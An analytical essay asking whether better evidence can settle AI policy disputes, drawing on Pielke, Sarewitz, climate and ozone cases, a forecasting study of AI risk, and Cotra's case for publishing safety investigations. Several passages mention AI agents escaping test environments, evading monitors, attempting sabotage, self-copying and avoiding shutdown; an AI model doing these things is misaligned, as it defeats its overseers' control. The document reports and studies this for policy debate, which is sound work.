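Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) says governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release. The company treats uncertainty about how AI will develop as a reason to build institutions before a crisis, whereas opponents of SB 1047 had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait. But Microsoft asks only for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to prohibit the most dangerous abilities altogether. Like Casper and colleagues, it requires less evidence to justify testing than to justify a ban.

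Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a testing law in early December for a different reason. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to models built overseas. Better evidence of danger would only partly address that concern, and an international agreement would address it more directly. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in September that he wanted to broker one, but Britain was not among the countries that signed the joint statement that month.

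## Would better evidence end the disagreement?

People who call for mandatory testing usually hope that better evidence will help everyone agree on what to do. Whether it does depends on what people disagree about. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke contrasts two extreme cases. In the first, people learn that a tornado may be heading for their building. They all want to survive, so they take shelter once they know it is coming. In the second, the same people debate whether abortion should be legal. Scientists can tell them a lot about pregnancy without bringing them closer to agreement, because the disagreement is about what is right.

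Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) contrasts people facing a tornado, who use information to choose between their options, with people arguing about abortion, who use it to justify a choice they have already made. If a scientist offers a relevant fact in the abortion debate, one side will probably use it against the other. She may also let her own moral views affect which facts she offers. Pielke calls scientists who do this "stealth issue advocates". According to *Devaluing Science*, The New Atlantis' review of his book, he worries that the public will come to see scientific conclusions as an extension of scientists' politics and give those conclusions less weight.

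Both cases are deliberately simple. A hospital told there is a 10 per cent chance of a tornado has to decide whether to move patients who might die on the way, and Ana and Carl might disagree about what to do. Some people's views on abortion depend partly on facts, such as when a foetus can feel pain. Pielke's contrast also combines two conditions. Information settles the tornado case because people share a goal and can find out in time whether the tornado is coming. In some disputes, people share a goal but cannot get the facts.

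### Research that deepens a dispute

Sarewitz (2004) goes further than Pielke. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, he argues that research can intensify a dispute even when every scientist does good work. Research on climate change covers weather, farming, energy, economics and much else, and each discipline produces sound findings, so people on every side can find facts that suit their values. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity". In an essay for *American Scientist*, he describes scientific inquiry as "inherently unsuitable for helping to resolve political disputes".

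In one of his examples, oceanographers wanted to measure global warming by timing sound waves as they crossed the ocean. Biologists feared the noise would harm whales. The National Research Council could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took its report as permission to go ahead, and the biologists took it as support for their objections. Like the European and British experts on E171, the two groups placed the burden of proof on different sides.

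Sarewitz also discusses the American presidential election of 2000, in which George W. Bush's certified lead in Florida was 537 votes. Officials had left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show either too many votes or none. An unofficial recount for the Miami Herald found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots counted as valid. The Supreme Court ended the dispute 36 days after the election, and most Americans accepted the new president without agreeing on the count. Sarewitz concludes that people should first settle conflicts over values through politics, and that only then can science help.

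Counting would have settled the 2000 presidential election in Florida if Bush had led by half a million votes, since no rule about doubtful ballots could have changed the result. The Supreme Court could end the dispute only because both sides accepted its authority, and no court has similar authority over AI companies in every country.

### Nuclear waste and the ozone layer

Evidence did not end the dispute over Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. The site's safety depended partly on how fast water seeped through the rock. In the early 1980s hydrologists estimated 4 to 10 millimetres a year. Further research lowered the estimate to between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, low enough for the site to meet the safety standards, and that estimate held for more than a decade.

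Critics then pushed the Energy Department to drill a tunnel. Water inside the mountain contained traces from atmospheric nuclear tests, so it had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts raised the estimated range to 1–30 millimetres a year, which barely overlaps the earlier one. Attempts to repeat the water analysis gave inconsistent results, and Sarewitz writes that 20 years of research seemed only to have increased the uncertainty.

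The research was still useful because it exposed an overconfident estimate. The department that wanted to build the site had paid for the earlier studies, and its scientists had little incentive to question a convenient estimate. But even a reliable estimate would not have satisfied a Nevadan who thought it unfair for one state to take the whole country's waste.

Evidence did more to end the dispute over chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed this but promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over much of the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica.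 Later that month DuPont announced that it would phase out the chemicals.

This case resembles the tornado example, since nobody wanted more ultraviolet light and DuPont had said in advance what would change its mind. Factors other than the evidence also contributed. Governments had already agreed in 1987 to cut production by half, and DuPont expected to sell substitutes, so giving up the old chemicals had become less costly.

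The two cases suggest that Sarewitz is right about some disputes but that his general claim is too strong. Scholars give less attention to disputes that evidence settles quickly. High stakes may also increase both research and controversy, in which case the research need not have caused the controversy.

### Science literacy and climate change

Many people blame disagreement about climate change on ignorance of science. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this explanation in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, using a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10 and answered questions that tested their knowledge of basic science and their ability with numbers. If ignorance were the problem, people who answered more questions correctly should have been more worried and agreed with one another more.

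People who scored higher on science knowledge and numeracy were slightly less worried. Participants who favoured social hierarchy and wanted society to leave individuals alone rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated it at 7.4. The gap between these two groups was wider among the higher scorers. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern for nuclear power.

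Their explanation is that an ordinary person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate but can greatly affect her friendships. An oil worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about climate change may lose friends, and so may a professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Both therefore have a reason to believe what their friends believe, and people who reason well are better at finding evidence for those beliefs.

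However, the widening was small. Within each group, scores accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in concern (correlations of 0.08 and −0.12). The study was not an experiment, so people with high scores may have read more about climate change from sources they trusted. The science questions covered subjects such as electrons and antibiotics, and participants received no new evidence about the climate. The result is a good reason to doubt that general scientific education would end the disagreement, but it is less informative about the effect of strong evidence on the disputed question.

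Later experiments suggest that such evidence can change minds. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes research in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model, which answered their particular reasons with facts. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower, and the conversations also reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human. This is encouraging, because people often want to keep such beliefs. But the model had plenty of evidence against the theories, and nobody has comparable evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

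### Eight weeks of argument about AI

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested whether careful argument could narrow the disagreement about AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 people who were worried about AI to find out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives the median answers to this and other questions.

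| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in most economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
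| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The discussion caused little of the small change in the main estimates. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

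Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a test. The median worried participant put the chance of this at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 1 per cent. Yet learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair's risk estimates only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Even if METR reported all three abilities, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the median worried participant would put it at 25 per cent.

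The sceptics could not, without contradicting themselves, expect new evidence to change their minds by much. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent cannot think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent risk already amounts to 0.1 per cent. If she thought such evidence more likely, she should raise her estimate now.

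Many of the differences went beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Apart from a question about economic growth by 2070, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and AI safety researchers for the worried group.

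The participants were few, and Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen them because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts in general. Collaborations between scientific opponents sometimes do more to change beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, of 29 scholars in 13 such projects, about 34 per cent said someone had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and the rest found the answer complicated. All 29 had finished their projects, so these figures leave out projects that broke down. But such scholars can often test their theories in a joint study, and nobody can run a study to find out whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

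### How forecasts had moved by late 2026

Some factual disagreements about AI have since ended. In a larger tournament in 2022, forecasters estimated when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute also found that people whose short-term forecasts were more accurate were no more or less worried about long-term risks, so the resolved questions gave little guidance on whom to believe about catastrophe.

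Experts and superforecasters later gave fairly similar dates for AI's progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected AI to win the mathematics medal five years later than the experts did. The questions differ, but the comparison suggests that measurable progress brought the groups closer.

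The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update changed the dates only slightly but used better evidence. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

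These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and people can accept an early date without expecting a disaster. The participants in 2023 treated many kinds of technical progress as weak evidence of danger. For example, the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030, and at 0.10 per cent if it did not.

Some researchers and company leaders have nevertheless become more worried about losing control of AI. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that they now considered the risk urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. She attributed this to AI agents escaping from test environments that year and to an apparent acceleration in AI progress. Such escapes are closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted in 2023 than a mathematics medal is, but escaping from a test environment is easier than surviving indefinitely outside it.

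Evidence of danger can also make people's estimates differ more for a while, even if everyone interprets it the same way. Suppose an incident multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 10. Someone who starts from the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12 per cent moves to 1.2 per cent, and someone who starts from the worried group's 20 per cent moves to 71 per cent. The gap grows from 20 to 70 percentage points. If further evidence multiplied the odds by another 100, their estimates would be 55 and 99.6 per cent, and they would probably support the same policy. Reassuring evidence would bring the estimates together sooner. If it divided the original odds by 10, they would be 0.01 and 2.4 per cent.

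### Publishing what investigators find

Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. She has worked on investigations at METR, and thinks readers should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Readers would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could form their own views from its reports.

Much of the current discussion is about having outsiders verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks this is premature because the claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. She wants investigators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses about a danger and look for ways to test them.

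She expects publication to help in three ways. Companies could learn one another's methods in enough detail to copy them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Outside scientists could take part in debates about safety standards, which they now struggle to do because companies know so much more. Readers could also judge the investigators, so a company would gain less by hiring a friendly one.

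Part of this argument is about values. Cotra notes that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less from faster progress than company employees would. She therefore expects that standards would balance safety and speed very differently if outsiders helped write them. Publication would change both how much evidence there is and who weighs it.

Companies have reasons to keep some evidence secret. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's study of its research to avoid helping competitors. Cotra accepts that such redactions will continue. She cites the report on one of the 2026 incidents as a good example, but even there METR described its methods without publishing its prompts or code.

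Security is another reason for secrecy. A precise account of how an agent evaded a monitor might help others do the same. Investigators could share such details only with a regulator or a group of vetted scientists. More people could then check the conclusions, but the public would again have to trust someone else's judgement.

Readers may also weigh the same evidence differently, as people did when they interpreted vague ranges of numbers. Sarewitz would expect a long report to give each side more material for its case. If METR reported that a monitor had caught 95 of 100 attempts at sabotage, a company could call the monitor effective, while its critics could reply that an agent would probably succeed about five times in 100 attempts. Publishing the result would still help, because both sides could see that they agreed that the monitor had caught 95 attempts and were arguing about whether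 five failures were too many.

### Which AI disputes evidence could settle

The question of how much AI helps novices make biological weapons is fairly close to the tornado case. Almost everyone wants to prevent an engineered pandemic, so a large enough trial with current models could change the decisions of people who now disagree. Researchers can also measure how often agents evade monitoring and how often safeguards fail. This evidence would be especially useful if companies agreed in advance how to respond to each result, as DuPont had done, at least broadly.

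The chance of an existential catastrophe is harder to classify. The sceptics and the worried group both wanted humanity to survive and disagreed mainly about facts, like people arguing over whether a tornado is coming. But the evidence may come too late to help. The claim that competitors would go ahead if one company paused is also factual but hard to check.

Other disputes are more like the one over abortion, in that better evidence would not settle them. Someone who thinks no company may endanger people who never agreed to the risk will not change her mind because a test lowers the estimated risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Evidence also cannot show how many deaths from misuse would be too many in exchange for faster medical research.

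People in the same argument may disagree for different reasons. An executive may ask for more research to avoid saying how much risk he accepts, and a campaigner may dispute his risk estimates even though she would oppose the technology at any level of risk. Asking each of them what they would do if the other's estimates were right would show whether better evidence could help. It would not bring them together if the executive would still release the technology and the campaigner would still ban it. If both would change their minds, they have good reason to fund a better estimate.

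One participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues classed as a sceptic wrote that governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying as to a 25 per cent chance, because both were "too damn high". A worried participant who agreed with this could support the same precautions as the sceptic today, although the two might never agree on how likely such a catastrophe is.
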